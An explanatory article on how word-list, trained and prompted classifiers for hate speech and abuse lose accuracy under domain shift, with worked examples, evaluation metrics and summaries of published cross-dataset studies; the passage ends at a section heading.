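# Dictionary and Supervised Classifiers for Harmful Text Under Domain Shift

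## What are dictionary and supervised classifiers, and what is domain shift?

A harmful-text classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless. Harmful text means hate speech, threats, harassment and similar abuse. In the context of language models, it also means requests for dangerous help. Online platforms use these classifiers to moderate posts, and social scientists use them to measure abuse in collections too large to read. Companies that run language models use them to screen users' prompts and the models' responses.

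Most systems for detecting harmful text have used either a dictionary or a supervised classifier. A dictionary, also known as a lexicon or word list, is a fixed list of words or phrases with a rule for turning matches into a score or a label. A supervised classifier is a model that learns from labelled texts how to label new ones. Large language models have added the prompted classifier, a general model that receives a written definition of the category and labels texts without any training on the task. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) reports that platforms started with keyword filters, which users evaded with minor alterations, then moved to models trained on labelled posts, and now use language models with the platform's policy in the prompt. The older designs are still in use. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls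 supervised learning the most common way to classify text and notes that handwritten word lists can be components of modern systems.

People tend to build a classifier, whatever its design, on one collection of texts (the source corpus) and run it on another (the target corpus). Domain shift is any difference between the two that can change the classifier's performance. In their overview of automated text analysis, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) gave an early warning that dictionaries can produce serious errors when used outside the domain they were developed for. Trained models carry a similar risk. In *Studying Political Decision Making With Automatic Text Analysis*, Van Atteveldt, Welbers and van der Velden (2019) caution that a classifier trained on texts from another domain may do worse on a researcher's own texts, and that the researcher should validate it on those texts before using it.

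### One comment, three classifiers

Take an invented comment from a news site: "Those idiots are vermin, send them home."

A dictionary classifier splits the comment into words and looks each one up in a list of weighted words. Suppose the list gives "idiots" a weight of 1 and "vermin" a weight of 2, and contains none of the comment's other words. The classifier adds the weights to get 3 and compares the sum with a threshold. If the threshold is 3, the comment counts as harmful.

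People use their judgement to choose the words, the weights and the threshold. If the list had left out "vermin", the comment would have scored 1 and passed. With the threshold at 2, the list would also flag a tenant's complaint about vermin in the kitchen. Anyone can trace such a mistake to a line in the list, and van Atteveldt and colleagues describe rule-based methods as possibly the most transparent in automatic text analysis.

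A supervised classifier also adds up weights, at least in its simplest form, logistic regression, but an algorithm sets them. The first step turns the text into features, which are numbers that describe it. Here the features are counts of words and word pairs: "idiots" 1, "vermin" 1, "send them" 1, "home" 1. Each feature has a weight, say 1.2, 1.5, 0.9 and −0.3, and a constant called the bias, say −2.1, shifts the total. The sum is

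z = 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.9 − 0.3 − 2.1 = 1.2

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts this sum into a probability between 0 and 1, here about 0.77. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier labels the comment harmful. The pair "send them" contributed 0.9 to the sum, but it looks harmless, and few people compiling a word list would think to include it.

In the training procedure that Jurafsky and Martin set out, all weights start at zero, so the first prediction for any text is 0.5. If the comment above comes first and its label is "harmful" (1), the error is 0.5. The algorithm then changes each weight by the error times the feature's value times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weights for all four features and the bias rise from 0 to 0.05. "Home" now counts as much towards harm as "vermin" does. The two weights separate only with further examples, as harmless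 comments containing "home" lower its weight. If the source corpus has few such comments, the weight stays too high, which is one way topic words mislead trained models.

Larger supervised classifiers, such as those built on the language model BERT, learn the features as well as the weights. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as, in effect, many stacked logistic regressions. These classifiers can use context that word counts miss, but nobody can explain their decisions by reading a short list of weights.

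People take part in this process mainly as labellers. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) show how much work careful labelling takes. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and recruited 36 annotators, three for each language or country. The annotators followed written guidelines with three classes (hateful, offensive, neutral). They practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A majority vote then decided each label. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but this makes the task look somewhat easier than it is, since most tweets are plainly neutral.

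The builder of a prompted classifier combines an instruction, a definition or policy, and the comment into one input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model returns a label, a probability that the content violates the policy, and a written rationale. Suppose the builder uses the definition from *HateDay*, which counts a text as hateful if it promotes violence or directly attacks, abuses or threatens people because of a characteristic such as gender or race. "Vermin" is an attack, but the comment alone does not show who "those idiots" are. The answer is fairly clear if the comment appears under an article about refugees, but the model cannot determine it from an input that omits the article. Dictionaries and supervised classifiers have the same problem when they process a comment without its thread. Tonneau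 and colleagues found that a substantial share of the neutral tweets that models scored as most hateful were posts that could not be judged without such context, usually replies.

With this design, people use their judgement to write the definition, and small choices there have effects that are hard to foresee. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke published definitions into 14 elements, such as the target of the hate and its potential consequences, and tested different definitions on three language models and three datasets. The choice of definition affected performance differently from model to model, so a wording that works well with one model may not suit the model that replaces it. Palla and colleagues report that replacing paragraphs with bullet points or altering punctuation can change a model's output, and *Case as Judge*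 (2026) reports that minor rewording of a policy can reverse decisions on the same content.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) presents an agent that takes a person's one-sentence description of a domain, retrieves sources and drafts a policy from them. Its results were competitive with expert-written sections in several domains. Palla and colleagues point out that moderators often have to compare a model's decisions with human labels or expert judgements to learn whether it applies a policy as intended. Labelled texts are therefore still needed for testing, even though prompting requires no training set.

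### Measuring the errors

Each of these classifiers can flag harmless texts and miss harmful ones. Suppose one processes 1,000 comments, 100 of which human labellers judged harmful. It flags 90 of those 100 and 9 of the 900 harmless comments.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (90 of 99, or about 91%). Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags (9 of 900, or 1%). Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both concern false alarms, but precision is calculated over flagged texts rather than harmless ones.

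Accuracy, the share of all texts that receive the right label, is 98.1% here. Accuracy is misleading when harmful texts are rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain pie company. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" reaches 99.99% accuracy but finds none of the 100. Researchers therefore usually report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. In the example with 98.1% accuracy, F1 is 0.90 for the harmful class and 0.99 for the harmless class, and macro-F1 is 0.95.

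All these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *HateDay* uses average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Unlike AUC, average precision tends to fall when harmful texts become rarer, so figures from corpora with different shares of harmful text are not directly comparable.

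Calibration is how closely a classifier's predicted probabilities match how often texts are actually harmful. If the logistic regression above is well calibrated, about 77 of every 100 comments with a score of 0.77 are harmful. A classifier can rank texts perfectly and still be badly calibrated. The dictionary's score of 3 can't be read as a probability until someone checks what share of comments with that score are harmful.

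### Three ways a corpus can shift

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) set out consistent terms for a field where researchers had used the same name for different concepts and different names for the same concept. They define dataset shift as any difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which for text means how often each combination of text and label occurs. They distinguish three types of dataset shift.

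Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of texts, P(text), while the correct label for any given text stays the same, so P(label | text) does not change. Suppose the abuse in a source corpus is aimed mostly at women and religious minorities, and the abuse in the target corpus mostly at supporters of political parties. Annotators following the same guidelines would label any given comment the same way in both corpora, but many of the target comments are of a type that was rare in the classifier's training data. Tonneau and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between the groups that academic datasets emphasise and the groups that Twitter users most often attacked. In their German sample, political hate made up 66% of all hate.

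Prevalence shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in the share of harmful texts. P(label) changes, while P(text | label), the mix of texts within each class, does not. An example is a classifier built on a corpus in which 10% of comments are abusive and then applied to a forum with the same kinds of abuse and the same kinds of ordinary talk, but where only 0.1% of comments are abusive. Because the texts within each class are the same as before, recall and the false positive rate stay where they were. Precision does not. With prevalence p, recall R and false positive rate F, the flagged harmful texts make up a share pR of the corpus and the flagged harmless ones a share (1 − p)F, so

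precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

For R = 0.90 and F = 0.01, precision is about 91% when 10% of texts are harmful and about 8% when 0.1% are. The table gives the counts for two corpora that each contain 100 harmful comments.

| | 10% harmful (1,000 comments) | 0.1% harmful (100,000 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless, flagged | 9 | 999 |
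| Harmless, passed | 891 | 98,901 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 91% | 8% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 99.0% |

At 0.1% prevalence and a 1% false positive rate, eleven of every twelve flags become false alarms, even though accuracy goes up. The false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right.

Prevalences this low are realistic. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.7% of tweets were hateful on average, with 0.2% in Kenya and 1.7% in India. With the recall and false positive rate above, the same classifier would have a precision of about 15% in Kenya and 61% in India. Source corpora usually contain far more abuse. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that labelling a random sample is inefficient when fewer than 3% of posts are hateful.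 Dataset builders therefore select posts in other ways, often with word lists, and accept a corpus whose distribution differs from real traffic.

Prevalence shift also spoils calibration. If the score of 0.77 was right at 10% prevalence, then by Bayes' rule a comment with the same features has only about a 3% chance of being harmful at 0.1% prevalence, but the classifier would still give it a score of 0.77.

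Concept shift occurs when the correct label for the same text differs between corpora, which means that P(label | text) changes. Tonneau and colleagues, whose guidelines treat politics as a possible ground for hate, give the tweet "Greens are vermin" (translated) as an example of hateful text. Under a policy that protects only traits such as race, religion and gender, the tweet would be rude but not hateful, and a classifier trained on their labels would misclassify it. Revising the rules has the same effect within a single platform. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data after a revision is often impractical, so a model trained on the old labels keeps applying the old rule, whereas moderators can edit the definition given to a prompted classifier. Concept shift also arises when words change meaning between corpora.

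The types of shift can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the same change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate and prevalence shift, and removes the overlap by requiring that under covariate shift the mix of texts within each class also changes. Real corpora can also shift in several ways at once. Moving from one platform to another, for example, may change the topics, the share of abuse and the rules. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such combinations aside because they considered them rarer than the pure types and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) finds no reason to think they are rare, which looks more plausible for harmful text. Even the mismatch of target groups in *HateDay* may be partly concept shift, if some of the older datasets left political abuse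 out of their definitions.

### Why the usual test does not reveal a shift

The standard way to test a supervised classifier is to split the labelled source corpus at random, train on one part and measure performance on the rest. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training texts, but van Atteveldt and colleagues observe that the test texts generally come from the same data as the training texts. Apart from chance variation, both parts have the same topics, the same share of harmful texts, and labels from the same annotators under the same guidelines. Their joint distribution is therefore the same, so by definition the test involves no domain shift.

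Cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different part held out each time, gives a steadier estimate of performance on more texts from the source corpus. A larger test set also measures only performance on that corpus. Dictionaries have the same limit if they are checked against labelled texts from the domain where they were developed. Detecting all three shifts requires texts from the target corpus, labelled according to the target's own definition.

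## Which works better when the training texts match the target texts?

The random-split test only shows which method works best for someone who already has labelled texts from the corpus they want to analyse. In such direct comparisons, supervised classifiers have nearly always beaten dictionaries. Their lead varies a great deal, and part of it comes from the labels rather than the model.

### Tone in economic news

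Much of the evidence comes from communication research, where a common task is to judge whether a news item is positive or negative about the economy. This should be easy for a dictionary because, as Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues (2020) point out in *What's the Tone?*, nearly everyone understands rising unemployment as bad and rising incomes as good. In their study, 22 student coders labeled the tone of Dutch economic news published by ten newspapers and five websites between February and July 2015. Agreement between the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 for headlines and 0.69 for full articles. The usual standard is 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

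The team then ran five off-the-shelf tools on the same texts. LIWC counts words from lists of positive and negative emotions. SentiStrength adds rules for negation and intensifiers, and its developers validated it on MySpace comments. Pattern takes its word list from 14,000 Dutch book reviews. Polyglot transfers sentiment from English words to Dutch ones through a network of translations and synonyms, and DANEW uses students' ratings of single words. The team also tried two tailor-made approaches. One searched for the word "recession", and the other used a list of 65 hope and fear words that Damstra and Boukes compiled for economic news.

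None of the tools came near the human standard. The best tool on headlines, Polyglot, had an alpha of 0.25 against the coders, and the best on full articles, LIWC, had 0.35. Averaging four of the tools gave 0.30 on headlines and 0.32 on full articles. LIWC, the most accurate tool, was right about 48% of the headlines, compared with 43% for a program that called every headline neutral.

Some of the lists were fairly precise but missed most of the negative headlines. When the 65-word list marked a headline as negative, it was right 62% of the time, but it found only 4% of the negative headlines. LIWC had the same precision and found 19%. Polyglot found 37%, with a precision of 48%. On full articles, which give a short list more chances to match, the 65-word list reached an alpha of 0.25, about the same as Polyglot's 100,000-word vocabulary.

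The tools also disagreed with each other. SentiStrength and Pattern had an alpha of 0.09 on headlines and 0.07 on full articles, barely above chance, and no pair of tools exceeded 0.36. A researcher who swaps one tool for another may get a different result from the same news. Individual errors can cancel out in averages over many articles, and Boukes and colleagues conclude that precision may become acceptable at that level. That helps someone tracking the mood of the news by month, but not a moderator judging individual comments.

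Boukes and colleagues did not test a supervised classifier, but *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) did, again with Dutch economic headlines. It compared trained coders, crowd workers, numerous dictionaries, and both traditional and deep learning models. Trained coders and crowd workers did best. Machine learning, especially deep learning, did worse than both but substantially better than the dictionaries, none of which came close to acceptable validity. In *Automated Text Classification of News Articles*, Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues (2021) found that supervised classifiers outperformed dictionaries on several criteria when measuring the tone of the *New York Times*'s economic coverage.

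The ranking also holds for at least one task other than judging tone. Nelson, Burk and colleagues compared computer methods with careful hand coding of how 1,253 news articles treated inequality, and supervised learning came closest to reproducing the coders' labels.

Such comparisons somewhat favour the supervised models, though, because these learn from labelled texts of the same kind as the test texts. An off-the-shelf dictionary usually comes from a different kind of text, as Pattern's did from book reviews. Domain shift may therefore explain some of the dictionaries' lower performance.

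### Giving both methods the same labels

Macanovic and Przepiorka (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of text mining methods for short texts*, compared dictionaries and supervised models more fairly. They randomly split each of four labelled corpora into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Besides ready-made dictionaries, they tested custom dictionaries generated from the same labelled texts that trained the supervised models.

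Their procedure selects words that are unusually common in one category. In their example, 100 of 1,000 texts express joy, and the word "happy" occurs 20 times in those 100 texts and 10 times in the other 900. That is 18 times as often per text, so "happy" goes on the list for joy. They tried two criteria for adding a word, the statistical significance of the difference and its size. They then put a text in a category if it contained at least one word from that category's list.

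The table gives the micro-averaged F-score of the best version of each method. Micro-averaging calculates precision and recall over all categories pooled together, so common categories count for more than rare ones, unlike in macro-F1.

| | Market feedback (7 motives) | Election tweets (moral norms) | Reddit posts (6 emotions) | Tweets (hate speech, offensive, neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts | 2,000 | 3,832 | 10,000 | 24,783 |
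| Ready-made dictionary | 0.329 | 0.492 | 0.369 | 0.611 |
| Custom dictionary | 0.537 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.845 |
| Supervised classifier (RoBERTa) | 0.779 | 0.696 | 0.690 | 0.907 |
| Prompted classifier (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) | 0.499 | 0.409 | 0.492 | 0.897 |

RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored highest on all four corpora. Comparing the custom dictionaries with the ready-made ones gives an idea of how much the lack of labels hurt the ready-made ones. On the hate speech tweets, deriving the word list from labelled tweets raised the score by 0.23, and replacing that list with RoBERTa added only another 0.06. On the market feedback and the Reddit posts, switching to RoBERTa helped slightly more than deriving the list from labelled texts had. On the election tweets, the custom dictionary did a little worse than the ready-made one, whose makers had designed it for the same moral categories and validated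 it extensively.

A well-matched dictionary can therefore do fairly well, but a custom one needs the same labelled texts as a supervised classifier. Its advantages are that people can read it and that it works better on rare categories. The rarest motive in the market feedback appeared in 3.7% of texts, or about 60 of the 1,600 used for training. RoBERTa detected no cases of three of the less frequent motives, and lowering its threshold did not help. The custom dictionary found many more of these cases but also produced false alarms.

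This exception matters for harmful text, which is usually rare too. Macanovic and Przepiorka suggest supplementing a supervised model with a custom dictionary when rare categories are important. Dun, Soroka and Wlezien also argue for combining the two in *Dictionaries, Supervised Learning, and Media Coverage of Public Policy* (2020).

### The hate speech tweets

Every method scored highest on the hate speech tweets, but much of this is due to the make-up of that corpus. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a website that compiles terms its users identify as hate speech. They downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users whose tweets matched, 85.4 million tweets in all, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least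 three crowd workers labelled each sampled tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither.

A majority of coders judged only 5% of the tweets to be hate speech, 76% to be offensive only and 16.6% to be neither. The list therefore had a precision of about 5% as a detector of hate speech. The coders unanimously judged 1.3% of the tweets to be hate speech. Some of the innocuous tweets were in the sample because the list includes words such as "charlie" and "bird".

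Later papers do not always report this correctly. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a lexicon of hateful words over time, cites the study for false positive rates as high as 76%. That figure is the share of matching tweets labelled offensive; about 95% of the matches were not hate speech. Because Davidson and colleagues labelled only tweets that matched the list, their data cannot be used to calculate a false positive rate in the usual sense or to estimate how much hate speech the list missed.

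The 5% also depends on a strict definition of hate speech. If a platform bans offensive language as well as hate speech, the same list has a precision of about 81% on the same tweets. Davidson and colleagues think their stricter criteria explain why their figure is lower than the 11.6% in a comparable Twitter study. They conclude that word lists are good at finding potentially offensive terms but bad at identifying hate speech, and they recommend a small, precise list over a large one if a list must be used.

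They also trained a logistic regression on the labelled tweets. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. The model wrongly labelled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech, but offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by more than thirteen to one, so false alarms outnumbered correct flags. The model's scores may be too high, because the team trained the final model on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. Its precision was still far better than the list's 0.05, but it missed almost 40% of the hate speech in the sample.

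The F-scores in the table hide the same weakness. When each text belongs to exactly one category, the micro-averaged F-score equals accuracy, and a program that labelled every tweet "offensive" would score about 0.77. The ready-made dictionary, drawn from the HurtLex lexicon, scored lower. RoBERTa scored much higher, at 0.907, but that figure does not show how many of the hateful tweets it found.

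The human labels used as the benchmark are also not very reliable. CrowdFlower, which supplied the coders, put their agreement at 92%, but Macanovic and Przepiorka give a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for the same corpus. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa discounts chance agreement, which is high when three-quarters of the texts fall into one category. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors are probably on tweets that reasonable people would label differently.

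### Where prompted classifiers rank

In the tests by Macanovic and Przepiorka, the better of two prompted classifiers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, beat the ready-made dictionary on three of the four corpora but beat the custom dictionary only on the hate speech tweets. It never beat RoBERTa. Its main weakness was false positives, which were almost twice as common as true positives on the market feedback and the election tweets. The prompts gave only the source of the texts and the names of the categories, so fuller instructions might have improved the scores.

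The supervised classifier also did better in a more recent comparison. Kermani, Oudlajani and colleagues (2026), in *Old wine in old glasses*, used 47,278 Persian tweets from the #MahsaAmini protest movement in Iran. They compared human coding with ParsBERT, a Persian version of BERT, and seven ChatGPT models, including o1 and 4.1. ParsBERT significantly outperformed all seven at identifying hate speech. The ChatGPT models struggled with both explicit incivility and subtle messages, and switching the prompt between English and Persian made little difference. Kermani and colleagues also cite an earlier test by Delbari and colleagues on 7,000 Persian tweets, in which ParsBERT had an F1 of 57.8 (out of 100) and GPT-3.5 had 43.5.

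It is not clear why GPT-4 nearly tied with RoBERTa on the English tweets when its successors clearly lost on the Persian ones. The models may be weaker in Persian, or the Persian categories may be harder. Kermani and colleagues also warn that a language model's training data may include public benchmark datasets, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. GPT-4 may have been trained on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues labelled, since they are public. All the prompted models in these tests are old by now, and newer ones may have closed the gap, at least in English.

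### Why the ranking does not settle the choice for a new corpus

In each of the four tests, RoBERTa was trained on a random 80% of the corpus that the test texts came from. These training sets had between 1,600 and about 19,800 texts, labelled in the same coding effort as the test texts. The custom dictionaries had the same advantage. Someone with a new, unlabelled corpus can't build either tool, but can use a ready-made dictionary, a prompted classifier, or a supervised classifier trained on other texts.

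The tests above come fairly close to the real situation for ready-made dictionaries and prompted classifiers, because neither method used labels from the target corpus. The dictionaries scored from 0.33 to 0.61 and the prompted classifiers from 0.41 to 0.90. The supervised classifiers did use such labels, so their scores do not show how much accuracy they would lose without them. On the hate speech tweets, RoBERTa scored 0.30 higher than the ready-made dictionary, so a similar classifier trained on other texts could lose a good deal of accuracy and still beat the dictionary. RoBERTa's lead over GPT-4 was only 0.01, so almost any loss would reverse that order.

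## Why does a supervised classifier lose accuracy on a new corpus?

A supervised classifier learns whatever patterns separate harmful texts from harmless ones in its training corpus. Some of these patterns relate to abuse itself, while others are specific to that corpus. Both raise the score on a random split of that corpus, but the corpus-specific patterns are useless or misleading on other texts.

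Classifiers can learn to treat harmless words as signs of abuse, and the best-known example is "football". In 2016 Waseem and Hovy published about 16,000 tweets labeled for sexism and racism, which many researchers have since used to train hate speech classifiers. Many of the sexist tweets are about women in sport. *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues, 2018) found that supervised classifiers did much worse on corpora other than their own. It also reports that "football" occurs 90 times in the Waseem and Hovy tweets, and that 95% of those occurrences are in abusive tweets. The labels do not show whether a word makes a tweet abusive or merely tends to appear near abuse, so training gives "football" a large positive weight.

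Suppose a logistic regression trained on such tweets has a bias of −2 and weights of +2.5 for "football", +3 for a slur common in the training texts, and zero for every other word.

| Post | Sum | Probability of harm | Label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless post about football | −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 | 62% | harmful | harmless |
| Insult that never occurred in training | −2 | 12% | harmless | harmful |
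| The known slur | −2 + 3 = 1 | 73% | harmful | harmful |
| The known slur in a post about football | −2 + 2.5 + 3 = 3.5 | 97% | harmful | harmful |

The model flags the football post because it wrongly gives weight to football terms, and it passes the new insult because it has no weight for that insult. Both errors would be rare in a random split of the source corpus, because nearly all the football posts there are abusive and most insults in the test part also occur in the training part.

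A weight of 2.5 is modest for a word like "football". If it were the only feature and the bias stayed at −2, training would continue until football tweets got a probability of 95%, which takes a weight of about 4.9. In practice, training spreads some of that weight across other words in the same tweets.

The football error is a case of covariate shift. The source corpus has only four or five harmless mentions of football, too few to lower the word's weight.

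### Sampling by topic

Because abuse is rare, dataset builders seldom label purely random samples. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six English datasets to examine how other sampling methods affect a classifier. For three of them, the builders took a random sample and then raised the share of abuse, for instance by adding posts from users blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, the builders largely chose the topics. Waseem and Hovy, for example, searched for words likely to appear alongside abuse, and Kumar and colleagues picked Facebook pages on subjects that attract it.

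The words that best predict abuse depend on how the tweets were sampled. In the Founta dataset, a nearly random sample of tweets, they are mostly insults and swear words. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

Wiegand and his co-authors trained FastText, a simple and fast supervised classifier, on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at most about one flag in fourteen was correct.

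They also measured how much the usual test score depends on such words. In cross-validation on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75 when they deleted 25 topic words, and to 0.76 when they instead deleted the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used. Both deletions removed very little of the vocabulary, and the drops understate the problem because the team looked for topic words only among the 100 strongest predictors.

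Finally, they merged all kinds of abuse into one category, trained the same classifier on each dataset, and tested it on the others. The table shows the results on the Founta tweets. "Explicit" is the share of abusive posts that contain at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words.

| Training corpus | Texts | Sampling | Explicit | Macro-F1 on its own texts | Macro-F1 on the Founta tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
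| Founta (Twitter) | 59,357 | near-random | 76% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 312,737 | near-random | 77% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 1,525 | near-random | 65% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 15,000 | by topic | 33% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 16,165 | by topic | 44% | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 3,438 | by topic | 51% | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Differences between platforms explain little of the accuracy loss here, though researchers often blame them. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments did almost as well on the Founta tweets as the one trained on those tweets, while the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets lost about a quarter of a point. The amount of training data does not explain the gap either, since 1,525 texts from the Razavi corpus produced a better classifier than 16,165 tweets from Waseem and Hovy. Platform can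 still matter, and *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) repeats a warning by Salminen and colleagues that a model built on one platform may not work on others.

However, the corpora sampled by topic also contain more implicit abuse, which is harder to detect and gives a classifier fewer cues that carry over, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of sampling from that of implicit abuse. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) gives some further support to the role of sampling. It describes an experiment in which BERT models trained on the Founta and Zampieri datasets each did well on the other dataset, and the suggested reason is that the builders of both had used similar search terms.

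### A few prolific authors

Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones, according to Wiegand and colleagues. A classifier can therefore score well on them by learning the style and favourite subjects of three people.

To test how much this matters, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reran two neural-network methods with published F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on these tweets. Mistakes in the original tests had inflated those scores. One method used the test tweets when learning its word features. The other copied hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. With these mistakes corrected, macro-F1 was 0.73 and 0.80.

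Arango and colleagues then split the tweets by author, so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 fell to 0.44 and 0.35, and the classifiers found only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. They also trained both methods on the full Waseem and Hovy data and tested them on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a shared task on hate speech against immigrants and women, where both had a macro-F1 of about 0.47. Testing on new authors within the same corpus therefore lowered macro-F1 at least as much as testing on a new corpus.

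To reduce the loss in accuracy, they also limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from the corpus of Davidson and colleagues. The new training set was half as large, but macro-F1 on the SemEval tweets rose to 0.52 and 0.54, and F1 for the hateful class rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 and 0.62.

The second improvement is less impressive than it looks. A program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.59 for the hateful class, since 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful. The retrained classifiers wrongly flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets, up from 4% and 7% before retraining. The new training set also had different topics and a larger share of hateful tweets, so the improvement may not be due to the wider range of authors. The split by author is stronger evidence, although it is a severe test for a corpus in which so few people wrote most of the hate.

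### Different meanings of the labels

A classifier can also lose accuracy because the source and target corpora define abuse differently, which is called concept shift. Better sampling does not fix this, and it affects even a classifier that makes no errors on the source corpus. Most of the abusive tweets in the Davidson corpus are offensive rather than hateful, so a classifier that flagged exactly the abusive tweets would have a precision of about 6% on a platform that bans only hate speech.

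A category's name is a poor guide to its meaning. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* cites an observation by Fortuna and colleagues that "hate speech" in the Davidson data is very different from "hate speech", "racism" and "sexism" in the Waseem data, but fairly close to "identity hate" in the Kaggle data. Someone who chose a training corpus by matching label names would probably pick the wrong one.

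A classifier can also transfer well to one category and badly to another. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a classifier trained to detect toxic Wikipedia comments caught 94% of the tweets that Founta's annotators had labeled abusive, but the paper concludes that the Wikipedia data are not well suited to detecting sexist or racist tweets. What the Wikipedia annotators considered toxic evidently overlaps much more with general abuse on Twitter than with prejudice against particular groups.

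In *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) converted the labels of nine public English datasets to a common scheme and trained four types of model on them, from BERT to older classifiers based on word counts. Models trained on broad categories such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" generalized better to other datasets than models trained on "hate speech". A likely reason is that the broad categories depend more on openly abusive words, while what counts as hate speech depends on which groups and kinds of attack a definition covers.

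The type of model mattered too. Good performance on the source dataset was necessary for good performance elsewhere but did not guarantee it. The match between training and target categories mattered about as much, as did the share of the target's vocabulary missing from the source. A shared labelling scheme does not remove all the differences, because annotators applied the original labels under different guidelines.

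### Identity terms

A classifier can learn to treat words for frequently attacked groups as signs of abuse, even when the sampling is fairly good. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, using a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. By Bayes' rule, a comment with the word was therefore six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people described themselves as gay.

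To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues generated test sentences from templates, changing only the identity term. Any difference in score between two versions of a sentence must come from that term. They reduced the differences by adding harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected terms to the training data, and the classifier's overall performance stayed about the same.

Other corpora have stronger associations between particular words and abuse. In the Warner data, Wiegand and colleagues found that almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In the Kumar data, even common Arabic first names such as Azan and Nahid were strongly correlated with abuse.

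These associations are harder to avoid than the one with football. Most tweets about football are probably not abusive, so a random sample of them would correct the weight. On the Wikipedia talk pages, "gay" really was more common in toxic comments, and a larger sample from the same pages would have shown the same association. The weight becomes a serious problem when someone applies the classifier to, say, a support forum for gay teenagers, where most posts with the word are harmless and the classifier would wrongly flag posts by the people it should protect.

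### How much does topic matter on its own?

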